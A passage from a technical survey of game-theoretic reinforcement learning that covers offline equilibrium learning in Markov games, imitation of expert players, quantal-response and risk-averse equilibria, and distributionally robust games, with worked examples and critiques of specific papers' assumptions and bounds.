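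Cui and Du's positive result needs a stronger condition, unilateral coverage. Let (π*, ν*) be a Nash equilibrium. The data must cover (π*, ν) for every policy ν of player 2, and (π, ν*) for every policy π of player 1. The data cover a pair if every state and joint action the pair can reach at some step also has positive probability in the data at that step. The coefficient C* is the largest ratio of the probability under such a pair to the probability in the data. The early concentrability assumptions required similar coverage for every pair of policies, including pairs in which both players deviate from the equilibrium.

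In a matrix game with a pure equilibrium, unilateral coverage requires data on the equilibrium's row and column. That is 19 of the 100 cells when each player has ten actions. If the equilibrium mixes over all actions, as in rock, paper, scissors, the data must include every cell.

Cui and Du prove a matching impossibility result for the class of games and datasets in which at most one deterministic deviation is missing from the data and the ratio for every other deviation is at most 2(A + B), where A and B are the players' numbers of actions. For every algorithm, this class contains a game in which the output has a duality gap of at least 0.25, however large the dataset. With unilateral coverage, their tabular algorithm needs about C*SABH³/ε² episodes for S states. A lower bound of C*SH³/ε² carries over from the one-player problem, and they left open whether the factor AB is necessary.

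### Pessimistic minimax value iteration

*Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (Zhong, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) solves the offline problem for zero-sum games that are linear in joint-action features. Its algorithm, PMVI, runs the same two ridge regressions as OMNI-VI, with the same bonus, on the K episodes in the dataset, in a single pass from step H back to step 1. It subtracts the bonus from one fit to get the lower estimate Q⁻ₕ and adds it to the other to get the upper estimate Q⁺ₕ.

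PMVI differs in that it solves two zero-sum matrix games as stage games in each state. The game with payoffs Q⁻ₕ gives player 1's strategy and the value V⁻ₕ, and the game with payoffs Q⁺ₕ gives player 2's strategy and the value V⁺ₕ.

Each player therefore plans with the estimate that is worse for that player, whereas players in OMNI-VI plan with the better one. Because both stage games are zero-sum, PMVI needs neither a coarse correlated equilibrium nor rounding.

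Suppose instead that the missing cell in game 1 is row 2, column 2, which unilateral coverage allows. With 99 observations of each other cell and β = 1, the bonus is 1 for the missing cell and 0.1 for the others. Ignoring the small shrinkage from the ridge penalty, Q⁻ has rows (0.15, 0.4) and (0, 0), and Q⁺ has rows (0.35, 0.6) and (0.1, 1). Player 1 chooses row 1 and player 2 chooses column 1, which is the exact equilibrium. This holds for any missing payoff between 0 and 1.

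The proof shows where unilateral coverage comes in. With high probability, V⁻ is a true guarantee: player 1's output policy earns at least that much against any opponent. Let ν′ be player 2's strategy in the games with payoffs Q⁻. Player 1's strategy is a best response to ν′ in those games, so replacing it with π* cannot raise the estimated value above V⁻. In the true game, however, π* earns at least the equilibrium value against ν′. Player 1's loss is therefore at most the estimation error along the path that π* and ν′ take, which is at most two bonuses per step. The same argument for player 2, with a strategy π′ from the other games, gives

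gap ≤ 2β Σₕ E[√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)] under (π*, ν′) + 2β Σₕ E[√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ)] under (π′, ν*).

The computation can produce almost any strategies ν′ and π′, so the data must cover every deviation. Zhong and colleagues define the relative uncertainty of a dataset as the larger of the two sums of expectations, without the factor 2β, under the worst possible deviations. The gap is at most 4β times the relative uncertainty. They also prove that no algorithm can keep its gap below a constant multiple of the relative uncertainty in every linear game, so PMVI's gap is within a factor of about dH of the best possible.

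If the data cover all unilateral deviations in feature space up to a constant, the gap is about √(d³H⁴/K), so about d³H⁴/ε² episodes are enough to reduce it to ε. OMNI-VI has the same bound but collects its own data. PMVI also works when the players who produced the data adapted over time or chose their actions adversarially, as long as rewards and next states follow the game's reward and transition functions.

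PMVI needs much less computation than self-play because its estimates never change after the single pass. With 10⁷ episodes of ten steps, it solves about 2 × 10⁸ linear programs, compared with 5 × 10¹⁴ for OMNI-VI.

### Weighting the data by variance

The factor β ≈ dH is larger than necessary by a factor of √d, which comes from the net argument, and a factor of H, which comes from treating all transitions as equally noisy. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Xiong, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) removes both, first for one player and then for zero-sum games.

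To remove the √d, they split the estimated value function into the true optimal function V* and the remaining error. V* does not depend on the data, so the ordinary regression bound applies to it without a net of candidate functions. The remaining error does need the net, but with enough data it is so small that the net costs little. To remove the H, the algorithm weights the regression by variance, as Nash-UCRL does, and sets aside half of the data to estimate the variance of V* at the next state. For one player, the loss compared with the optimal policy is then about

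√d Σₕ E[√(φᵀΣₕ⁻¹φ)], with Σₕ = λI + Σ φφᵀ/σ²,

where the expectation is over the optimal policy's path and σ² is the variance, kept between 1 and H². In a game, the algorithm runs both of PMVI's regressions with such weights, and the expectations are again over unilateral deviations. Xiong and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that the result for games is nearly optimal.

Since σ² is at most H², the new bound is never worse than PMVI's. If transitions are nearly deterministic, it is smaller by a factor of √d·H. For d = H = 10, this means the same accuracy requires about a thousand times fewer episodes.

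These gains require data that cover every direction of the feature space, not just the unilateral deviations. Let κ be the smallest eigenvalue, over all steps, of the average of φφᵀ in the data. The one-player theorem requires at least d²H⁶/κ episodes. Because features have length at most 1, κ is at most 1/d, so for d = H = 10 the theorem applies only with at least about 10⁹ episodes. PMVI already reaches a gap of 1 with about 10⁷ episodes, so the weights are mainly useful for high accuracy.

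### Choosing among whole policies

Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023), in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, go beyond linear features and study discounted games with any number of players and general rewards. Their algorithm, BCEL (Bellman-Consistent Equilibrium Learning), takes as input a class Π of stationary joint policies and, for each player i, a class Fᵢ of functions of the state and joint action.

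1. For every policy in Π, and for every policy that results when one player deviates from it, BCEL finds the functions in Fᵢ that fit the data as action-values of that policy. The test of fit is the one in GOLF_with_Exploiter, with targets r + γf(s′, π) and with Fᵢ itself as the comparison class.
2. The largest and smallest initial values among these functions are an upper and a lower bound on the policy's true value.
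3. The estimated gap of a policy π is the upper bound for a deviation minus the lower bound for π, for whichever player and deviation make this difference largest.
4. BCEL outputs the policy with the smallest estimated gap.

With high probability, the true gap is at most the estimated gap, apart from errors in the function class. BCEL uses the same procedure for Nash equilibria, CEs and CCEs, changing only the policies and deviations it considers. The guarantee covers only deviations within the given classes, but this restriction doesn't weaken it if the classes include a best response to each policy.

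The two assumptions are realizability and completeness of Fᵢ, here for every policy in Π and every deviation from it. Small violations add an error term to the bound. If the data also satisfy unilateral coverage with coefficient C, the number of transitions needed for a Nash gap of ε is about

C log(|F||Π′|)/((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

for rewards between 0 and 1, where F combines the players' function classes and Π′ is the policy class including deviations. The coefficient C compares average Bellman errors instead of probabilities, so it can be much smaller than C* when the functions generalise well.

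BCEL often needs less than unilateral coverage. In a three-by-three example by Zhang and colleagues, half of the data might be on the equilibrium cell and only 0.1% on each of the four deviations from it. An analysis based on unilateral coverage requires an accurate estimate of every deviation, which takes about 10⁷ samples for ε = 0.01. But about a thousand samples are enough to show that the deviations are clearly worse than the equilibrium. After that, only the equilibrium cell has to be estimated accurately, so about 2 × 10⁴ samples are enough. Unilateral coverage is still necessary in the worst case, as in the result of Cui and Du, where one deviation never appears in the data.

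BCEL is impractical because it evaluates every policy separately, and each evaluation requires a search over Fᵢ. With 100 states and five actions, one player has about 10⁷⁰ deterministic stationary policies. The number of samples needed depends only on the logarithm of this number, about 161, but evaluating that many policies is infeasible. Zhang and colleagues left open whether any efficient offline algorithm can find a CE or CCE, even in tabular games. For linear games, *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) avoids the search over whole policies by working backwards through the steps and running a no-regret algorithm in each stage game. This finds an approximate CCE under unilateral coverage. The data are human preferences between trajectories instead of rewards.

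The number of players also matters, because log|F| grows exponentially with it when F consists of tables over joint actions. Zhang and colleagues therefore give a variant that fits only state values and reweights each transition by how much more likely the evaluated policy is to choose its joint action than the policy that collected the data. These weights can also grow exponentially with the number of players. If the data come from ten players who each choose uniformly among five actions, a weight can be as large as 5¹⁰, or about ten million. The weights are much smaller when players deviate from an equilibrium one at a time. For example, if the players follow a pure equilibrium half of the time, and otherwise one randomly chosen player picks a random action while the rest keep to the equilibrium, the weights for the equilibrium and all unilateral deviations are at most 100.

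### Replacing pessimism with a reference policy

Unilateral coverage depends on an equilibrium the learner does not know, so nobody can check from the data alone whether it holds. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) calls this circular and instead requires coverage around a fixed, known reference policy.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, use a reference policy to do without bonuses. Their algorithm fits action-values by least squares over a general class that satisfies completeness. In each stage game, both players pay a penalty of 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions) from their reference policies. Against a fixed opponent, a player's best strategy is then proportional to

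π_ref(a | s) · exp(ηQ(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) averages over the opponent's actions. An action that the reference policy never takes keeps probability zero, however high its estimated value. If the reference policies stay close to the data, this does the work of a pessimistic bonus.

Under unilateral coverage, the duality gap in the game with penalties shrinks as 1/n in the number of episodes n, instead of the usual 1/√n. Replacing the exact equilibrium computation with T rounds of gradual policy updates adds an error of order 1/√T. However, with uniform reference policies, the penalty can change a player's total payoff by up to H log A/η, so approximating the original game to within ε requires η of order H log A/ε. If the constant in the 1/n rate grows in proportion to η, as is usual for this kind of proof, the advantage over 1/√n disappears for the original game.

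### Imitating expert players

Sometimes the dataset contains no rewards, only the states and actions of experts who play an equilibrium. Such data would be enough to solve the two matrix games above, because the experts choose row 1 and column 1 in one game and row 2 and column 2 in the other. In games with more than one step, copying the experts recovers their behaviour in the states they visit, but an opponent who deviates can steer the game to a state that the experts never reach, where the learner has nothing to copy.

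Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study this problem with per-player features in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*. They assume that each player's rewards and transitions are linear in that player's features when the other players follow the experts. Algorithms that learn CCEs with such features need a stronger condition, linearity against whole classes of policies. The experts' policies must also be limits of policies that choose actions with probability proportional to the exponential of a linear function.

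The simplest method, behaviour cloning, gives each player the policy that makes that player's expert actions most likely. Viano and colleagues measure its difficulty by a coefficient C_φ. This is the largest length, over candidate policies, players and steps, of a player's average feature vector when that player best-responds to the candidate policy and the opponent follows the expert. Length is measured in the norm √(xᵀΛ⁻¹x), where Λ is now the average of φφᵀ over the expert data. C_φ can be small even if a deviation leads to states missing from the expert data, as long as those states have features that the data cover well. With tabular features, a single unvisited state can make C_φ infinite. A constant feature gives C_φ = 1, but it can only represent games in which actions and states have no effect on what happens next.

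Behaviour cloning finds an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium from about H⁵C_φ²dB²/ε² expert episodes, where B ≥ 1 bounds the size of the unknown parameters. In the tabular case, the number of episodes must grow at least polynomially with the coefficient for any learner that cannot ask for more data.

A learner that can query the experts in any state it reaches does not need coverage. To collect data for player 1, the algorithm of Viano and colleagues lets player 1's expert play and trains player 2 to explore. Player 2 runs LSVI-UCB with all rewards set to zero and a slightly larger bonus, so it explores directions of the feature space that are still missing from the data. The algorithm records player 1's expert action in every state visited. After swapping the roles to collect data for player 2, it applies behaviour cloning to both datasets. The bound is H⁶d⁴B⁴/ε² episodes, or H⁷d⁴B⁴/ε² expert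 queries, and does not depend on C_φ. For d = H = 10 and B = 1, this is less than the bound for plain behaviour cloning only if C_φ is above 100.

In experiments on a 3 × 3 grid where two players race to a goal, behaviour cloning fitted the expert data perfectly but remained exploitable with tabular features and with features based on relative positions. It succeeded with features from a linear neural network. The interactive algorithm reduced the Nash gap with both feature sets on which cloning had failed, and was faster with the 80 relative features than with the 288 tabular ones.

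For larger games, Viano and colleagues replaced the fixed features with the last layer of a neural network trained during exploration, and used perfect solvers as experts. In Tic-Tac-Toe, this method closed the Nash gap, but behaviour cloning with a neural network did not. In Connect4, where computing the gap is infeasible, they instead measured how often the learned policy won as the first player.

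| Opponent | Interactive method | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response | 21% | 0% |
| Solver, noise level 1 | 32% | 0% |
| Solver, noise level 2 | 60% | 5% |
| Solver, noise level 3 | 81% | 21% |
| Solver, noise level 4 | 92% | 40% |
| Solver, noise level 5 | 97% | 54% |

The first player can force a win in Connect4, so an equilibrium policy for that player would win every game. The interactive method is much better than cloning, but its policy wins only 21% of games against an approximate best response, so it is still far from an equilibrium.

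## Equilibria that tolerate estimation error and changed dynamics

The algorithms so far aim to find an equilibrium of the game that produced the data. But a small error in an estimated payoff can greatly change the equilibrium of a stage game, and policies that are in equilibrium during training may do badly if the transition probabilities change afterwards. One remedy is to replace the Nash equilibrium with one that varies smoothly with the payoffs. Another is to look for policies that are in equilibrium when each player plans for the worst case over a set of possible transition probabilities.

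### Quantal response equilibrium

In a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, players choose better actions more often but not always. In the logit version, each strategy is a softmax of expected payoffs:

πᵢ(aᵢ) = exp(η uᵢ(aᵢ, π₋ᵢ)) / Σ_b exp(η uᵢ(b, π₋ᵢ)),

where uᵢ(aᵢ, π₋ᵢ) is what action aᵢ earns on average against the others' strategies. The precision η sets how strongly players react to payoff differences. At η = 0 they choose uniformly at random, and as η grows the equilibria approach Nash equilibria. The same strategy maximises the expected payoff plus 1/η times the strategy's entropy.

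Take again the game in which two players each earn 1 if both choose the first action, α if both choose the second, and 0 otherwise. In every logit equilibrium, both choose the first action with the same probability p, where

p = 1/(1 + exp(−η[p − α(1 − p)])).

The table compares the solution for η = 1 with the Nash equilibrium that common selection rules pick.

| α | Nash: probability of first action | Nash: payoff | Logit: probability of first action | Logit: payoff |
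|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.598 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 0.5025 | 0.50 |
| 1.01 | 0 | 1.01 | 0.4975 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.196 | 1.33 |

Between α = 0.99 and 1.01, the Nash strategy jumps from one action to the other, while the logit strategy's action probabilities change by only half a percentage point. But near α = 1, players using the logit strategy match only half the time, so their expected payoff is half that of either pure equilibrium.

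The entropy term limits how far a logit equilibrium can be from Nash. The entropy of a strategy over A actions lies between 0 and log A, so no player can gain more than (log A)/η by deviating in one step, or more than H(log A)/η over H steps. With ten steps and five actions, η must be at least about 16 to keep this bound at or below 1.

The smoothness is lost long before that. At α = 1, the equation for p has one solution if η is at most 2 and three if it is larger. For η = 4 the solutions are about 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98, so the algorithm again has to select an equilibrium. As η approaches 2, p also becomes more sensitive to α. Its derivative with respect to α has size η/(8 − 4η), which is 0.25 at η = 1 and 4.75 at η = 1.9. In a game with ten steps, a stage game's payoffs can be ten times as large, which lowers the threshold from 2 to 0.2. At that precision, the bound on a player's gain from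 deviating is 35 for two actions, although no player can earn more than 10. In the worst case, a precision low enough to ensure a unique equilibrium therefore gives no useful guarantee that the equilibrium is close to Nash.

### Risk aversion

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* uses the risk-sensitive quantal response equilibrium (RQRE), which Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi had proposed. It keeps the entropy term and makes players averse to uncertainty about what the others will do. With the entropic risk measure, player i values a strategy πᵢ at

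−(1/τ) log E[exp(−τ uᵢ(πᵢ, a₋ᵢ))], with a₋ᵢ drawn from π₋ᵢ,

instead of at its average payoff. A small τ gives nearly the average, and a large τ nearly the worst case. The formula is also what remains if an adversary may replace the others' strategies with any distribution but pays 1/τ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from π₋ᵢ.

For example, in a stag hunt, two players who both hunt stag get 4 each, a player who hunts hare gets 2 whatever the other does, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. If the partner hunts stag with probability 0.8, hunting stag is worth 3.2 on average. With τ = 1, its risk-adjusted value is 1.54, which is less than 2, so the player chooses hare.

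Mazumdar and colleagues proved that no-regret algorithms find an RQRE efficiently if players are risk-averse enough and their precision is low enough. The algorithms run on an enlarged game in which each player also faces its own adversary.

The 2026 paper describes the RQRE as unique by construction and states that if no payoff changes by more than x, the equilibrium policy changes by at most (c/μ)x, where c is a constant and μ grows with 1/η and with risk aversion. But the entropy term only ensures that each player has a unique best response to fixed opponents, which does not make the equilibrium unique. For risk-neutral players, c/μ is proportional to η and so is finite at η = 2, where the sensitivity in the 2 × 2 game becomes infinite. The stability result therefore needs the uniqueness and smoothness that the paper's appendix assumes. A sufficient condition is strong monotonicity, which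 roughly means that a player's own penalty outweighs the effect of the others' strategies on its incentives.

### RQRE-OVI

The paper's algorithm, RQRE-OVI, adapts the Nash Q-learning method NQOVI to this equilibrium. It uses features of the joint action. Before each episode, it goes through the steps from last to first and does the following at each one.

1. It computes an approximate RQRE of every stage game it needs at the next step, using the players' optimistic estimates as payoffs.
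2. It sets each player's value for the next state to the risk-adjusted payoff in that equilibrium plus the entropy term.
3. It applies another risk measure to the random next state, adds the reward, and uses the result as the regression target.
4. It fits the targets by ridge regression, adds the usual bonus, and caps the estimate at B = H(1 + (log A)/η), because the entropy terms enlarge the range of values.

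Regret has the same definition as for NQOVI, except that gains count in the risk-adjusted objective with entropy. For entropic risk it is at most about

B√(d³H³K) + KH(ε_env + ε_pol + ε_eq).

The three errors come from estimating the two risk measures and solving the stage games approximately. They add a term proportional to K to the regret bound, so they must shrink for the average regret to vanish. The leading term is NQOVI's √(d³H⁵K) multiplied by 1 + (log A)/η. With five actions and η = 1, this factor is 2.6, so reaching the same accuracy takes about seven times as many episodes.

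The bound assumes several things that are hard to establish. Even in a linear Markov game, the logarithm in the entropic risk measure makes backups nonlinear. The paper assumes that the equilibrium action-values are linear, but the proof also needs backups of the algorithm's estimates to be linear. The risk of the next state is also hard to estimate, since the error bound contains exp(τB), which is about 2 × 10¹¹ for B = 26 and τ = 1. Finally, a smooth equilibrium should make OMNI-VI's rounding step unnecessary, but the proof's covering argument holds the policy fixed while the estimates vary. The stability result could probably fill this gap where it applies.

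The experiments compare RQRE-OVI with NQOVI and with a risk-neutral version, QRE-OVI. Each method trained for 5,000 episodes with a single random seed and a small fixed bonus. (In the formula above, a larger τ means more risk aversion, but the experiments use the opposite convention.)

In a stag hunt on a 9 × 9 grid, the least risk-averse RQRE agents learned to hunt stag and earned a team return near 60, while the most risk-averse settled on hare and earned about 20. When the partner sometimes repeated one fixed action instead of following its policy, the hare hunters kept most of their return and the stag hunters lost much of theirs. These losses are measured relative to each method's own return, so a pair that kept only 40% of a return of 60 would still earn more than a pair that kept all of a return of 20.

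The other environment was Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup together. With a partner that deviated 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return, while NQOVI, QRE-OVI and the least risk-averse agents kept less than 40%. Paired with NQOVI agents they had not trained with, moderately risk-averse agents earned two to three times as much as their partners. QRE-OVI did about as well as NQOVI in these pairings, so risk aversion seems to matter more than smoothness. But both cooks receive the same reward for a delivery, so the gap in return between partners must come from the extra rewards for intermediate steps such as loading the pot, and it does not show that the mixed pairs delivered more soup.

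### Transitions that differ from training

The risk measure for the next state amounts to an adversary, often called nature, that changes the transition law at a price. A distributionally robust Markov game sets a limit instead. Around the training law P⁰, also called the nominal law, each player i has an uncertainty set. A common choice contains every distribution within total variation distance σᵢ, which means that nature may move a share σᵢ of the probability to other states. The worst-case Bellman backup is

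Qₕ,ᵢ(s, a) = rₕ,ᵢ(s, a) + min over P in the set of E[Vₕ₊₁,ᵢ(s′)], with s′ drawn from P.

In a robust equilibrium, no player can raise their own worst-case value by deviating.

In the two-step example, matching at step 1 leads to state M, worth 1/2 to player 1, and any other joint action leads to Z, worth 0. Let σ = 0.1 for both players. Player 1's worst case is a move to Z, so matching is worth 0.45 to player 1 and not matching is worth 0. Player 2's worst case is a move to M, so matching is worth −0.5 to player 2 and not matching is worth −0.05. The robust game is no longer zero-sum because the players have different worst cases.

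A learner can estimate the backup from ordinary training data because, for total variation,

min E[V(s′)] = max over α of { E⁰[min(V(s′), α)] − σ(α − min V) },

where E⁰ is the average under P⁰ and min V is the lowest value of any state. For player 1 after a match, α = 1/2 gives 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45.

The formula does not help if the worst case leads to states that never occur in training. Suppose training always moves to state y, where the learner earns 1 at every step, and never reaches state x, where one action also earns 1 per step and the other earns nothing. Nature can send play to x with probability σ, so a learner who prepares the wrong action for x loses about σH, and training never reveals which action is right. Zheng and Lin prove that any algorithm has worst-case regret of order σHK, so learning from play alone is impossible without further assumptions, even with one player.

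Three papers avoid it in different ways: one by Zheng and Lin, *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* by Gai and Shi (2026), and *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*. In the table, A is the largest number of actions available to any player.

| Result | Target | What nature may change | Function class | Data | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
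| Zheng and Lin | robust CCE, many players | each of the d measures behind the transitions | linear, joint action | play, in games with a fail state | regret dH·min{H, 1/σ}·√K |
| Gai and Shi, simulator | robust CCE, many players | each player's averaged transitions | linear, per player | any state on request | H⁹d³/ε⁴ samples |
| Gai and Shi, online | robust CCE, many players | each player's averaged transitions | linear, per player | play, plus worst-case environments on request | regret H²dA√T over T rounds |
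| *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games* | robust value, two players | transitions after each joint action | general, with full proofs for structured classes | play that covers the worst case | regret between √K and K^(2/3), under conditions |

### A fail state

The zero-value state that Zheng and Lin's bound requires can be an absorbing fail state that ends the game. The worst change in dynamics is then a move to that state, after which the learner has nothing to learn about play. The worst-case value equals 1 − σ times an average of the values of next states that occur in training, with their probabilities reweighted by a factor of at most 1/(1 − σ). (The paper's proposition has σ in place of 1 − σ, which does not fit its definition of the uncertainty set.) Because the worst case moves probability σ to the fail state at every step, no value exceeds 1/σ, which is why the bound contains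 min{H, 1/σ}.

Zheng and Lin point out that adding a fail state leaves the original game's values unchanged. It does change the robust values, because nature can now end the game in a failure that was impossible before. The assumption suits settings where failure is always possible, such as a patient's treatment, better than settings where a change in the dynamics only makes outcomes somewhat worse.

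Each transition in the game must be a mixture of d distributions over next states, and nature must change each distribution separately. This keeps the robust action-values linear, but it also means that the algorithm, DR-CCE-LSI, has to learn each distribution individually. Its bonus, β Σⱼ φⱼ√((Λ⁻¹)ⱼⱼ), may never shrink to zero. If every visit has the features (1/2, 1/2), the data can be used to estimate the even mixture but not either distribution. LSVI-UCB's bonus goes to zero in this case, while DR-CCE-LSI's stays near 0.7β. Zheng and Lin give a three-state example in which the bonuses add up to order K.

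Their √K bound therefore also requires that the features not collapse into fewer dimensions, that any d state-action pairs whose features span the space do so by a fixed margin, and that next states have a probability density. The last condition excludes games with finitely many states, including the five-state game in which they tested the algorithm. In that game, the algorithm's average reward fell much less than NQOVI's as the risk of failure rose.

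The dependence on d is optimal, partly because the bonus uses only the d diagonal entries of Λ⁻¹, so the net of candidate functions covers about d parameters per player instead of d². The gap to the single-player lower bound is a factor of √H. Closing it with variance weights would require value estimates that never increase, but value estimates in games can increase.

### Per-player features

Gai and Shi avoid the curse of multiagency with per-player features, as in independent linear Markov games. They also change the uncertainty set so that nature perturbs the transition law after it has been averaged over the other players' policies. Player i's worst-case backup then depends only on quantities that player i's features can represent.

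These sets are more pessimistic than sets around each joint action. Suppose the other player chooses between two actions with equal probability, one leading to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, and σ = 0.1. If nature changes the law after each joint action, it can lower the value only for the first action, from 1 to 0.9, so the average is 0.45. If it changes the averaged law, it can move 0.1 of the probability from the better state to the worse one, so the value is 0.4. Gai and Shi prove that robust Nash equilibria exist for such sets even with infinitely many states.

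With a simulator, their algorithm samples at most d(d + 1)/2 well-chosen state-action pairs per player, fits the training law by ridge regression, and updates the policies with exponential weights. For d = H = 10 and ε = 1, the bound is 10¹² samples.

For learning by play, Gai and Shi make the unusual assumption that the learner can submit a value function and a joint policy and receive episodes generated under the transition law in the uncertainty set that is worst for that value function. To learn about step h, the players follow earlier policies in such an environment for h − 1 steps, guided by pessimistic value estimates, and then take one step under the training law. The early steps lead to the states that matter in the worst case. The last step uses the training law because the linear model applies to its data, whereas the changed laws need not be linear.

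A robot simulator with adjustable physics might offer something similar, but it would have to find the worst law in the set by itself. The regret bound is also stated in rounds, not episodes. Its theorem sets the number of policy updates and the number of samples each equal to T, so m players use about mHT³ episodes in T rounds. With ten players, five actions, d = H = 10 and ε = 1, T is 2.5 × 10⁷ and the number of episodes is about 10²⁴. The bound's √T is therefore not comparable with the √K of Zheng and Lin.

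The feature assumption also limits Gai and Shi's result, because it requires linearity against every policy of the other players. Wang and colleagues' argument implies that, under this assumption, the players can influence one another's transitions in at most md states, even if the game has infinitely many. Nobody seems to have proved a robust result under the weaker condition that requires linearity only against the policies the algorithm uses.

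### General function classes for two players

*Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games* puts nature on player 2's side. The game then has a single payoff function for both players, and every stage game stays zero-sum. This models a defender facing both an attacker and unpredictable failures, but not two players who each guard against their own worst case.

The algorithm, ODRB (optimistic dual robust Bellman), picks the most optimistic candidate function that fits the data, as GOLF_with_Exploiter does, and has both players follow that function's minimax policies. Testing a candidate requires the worst-case backup, which ODRB estimates with a formula like the one above for total variation. It fits this estimate on old data and tests the candidates on new data, so no transition is used for both. In a share p of the episodes, one player switches to a best response in the fitted game, which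 adds data about deviations.

The paper assumes that the data cover every state visited in the worst case, up to a constant factor, instead of assuming a fail state. For general classes, the regret bound grows as √K plus a term pHK for the exploratory episodes. The general theorem assumes that the candidate test and the fitted backups reach the accuracy this bound requires. The paper proves this accuracy for several structured classes, including linear mixture games with total variation sets, under further conditions on the data. If only the best-response episodes provide coverage, a smaller p makes the estimates worse, and the best choice of p, about K^(−1/3), gives regret of order K^(2/3).

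Low regret does not guarantee that the policies form an equilibrium. The paper's regret compares the value of the pair (π, ν) with the value of the game, and a pair can match that value while one policy is easy to exploit, as the two-step example showed. A bad policy for player 2 can even make the regret negative. The paper acknowledges this, and its list of open problems includes convergence to an equilibrium, separate uncertainty sets for the two players, and automatic tuning.

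Its main experiment used a linear mixture game with eight features, 5,000 episodes and ten seeds. ODRB's return after deployment was 0.239, compared with 0.230 for a version that ignored the uncertainty. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.001 to 0.018, but it included zero under another setting of the algorithm. Removing the best-response episodes raised the return to 0.288 but made the estimated gap between the players' best deviations about nine times as large.
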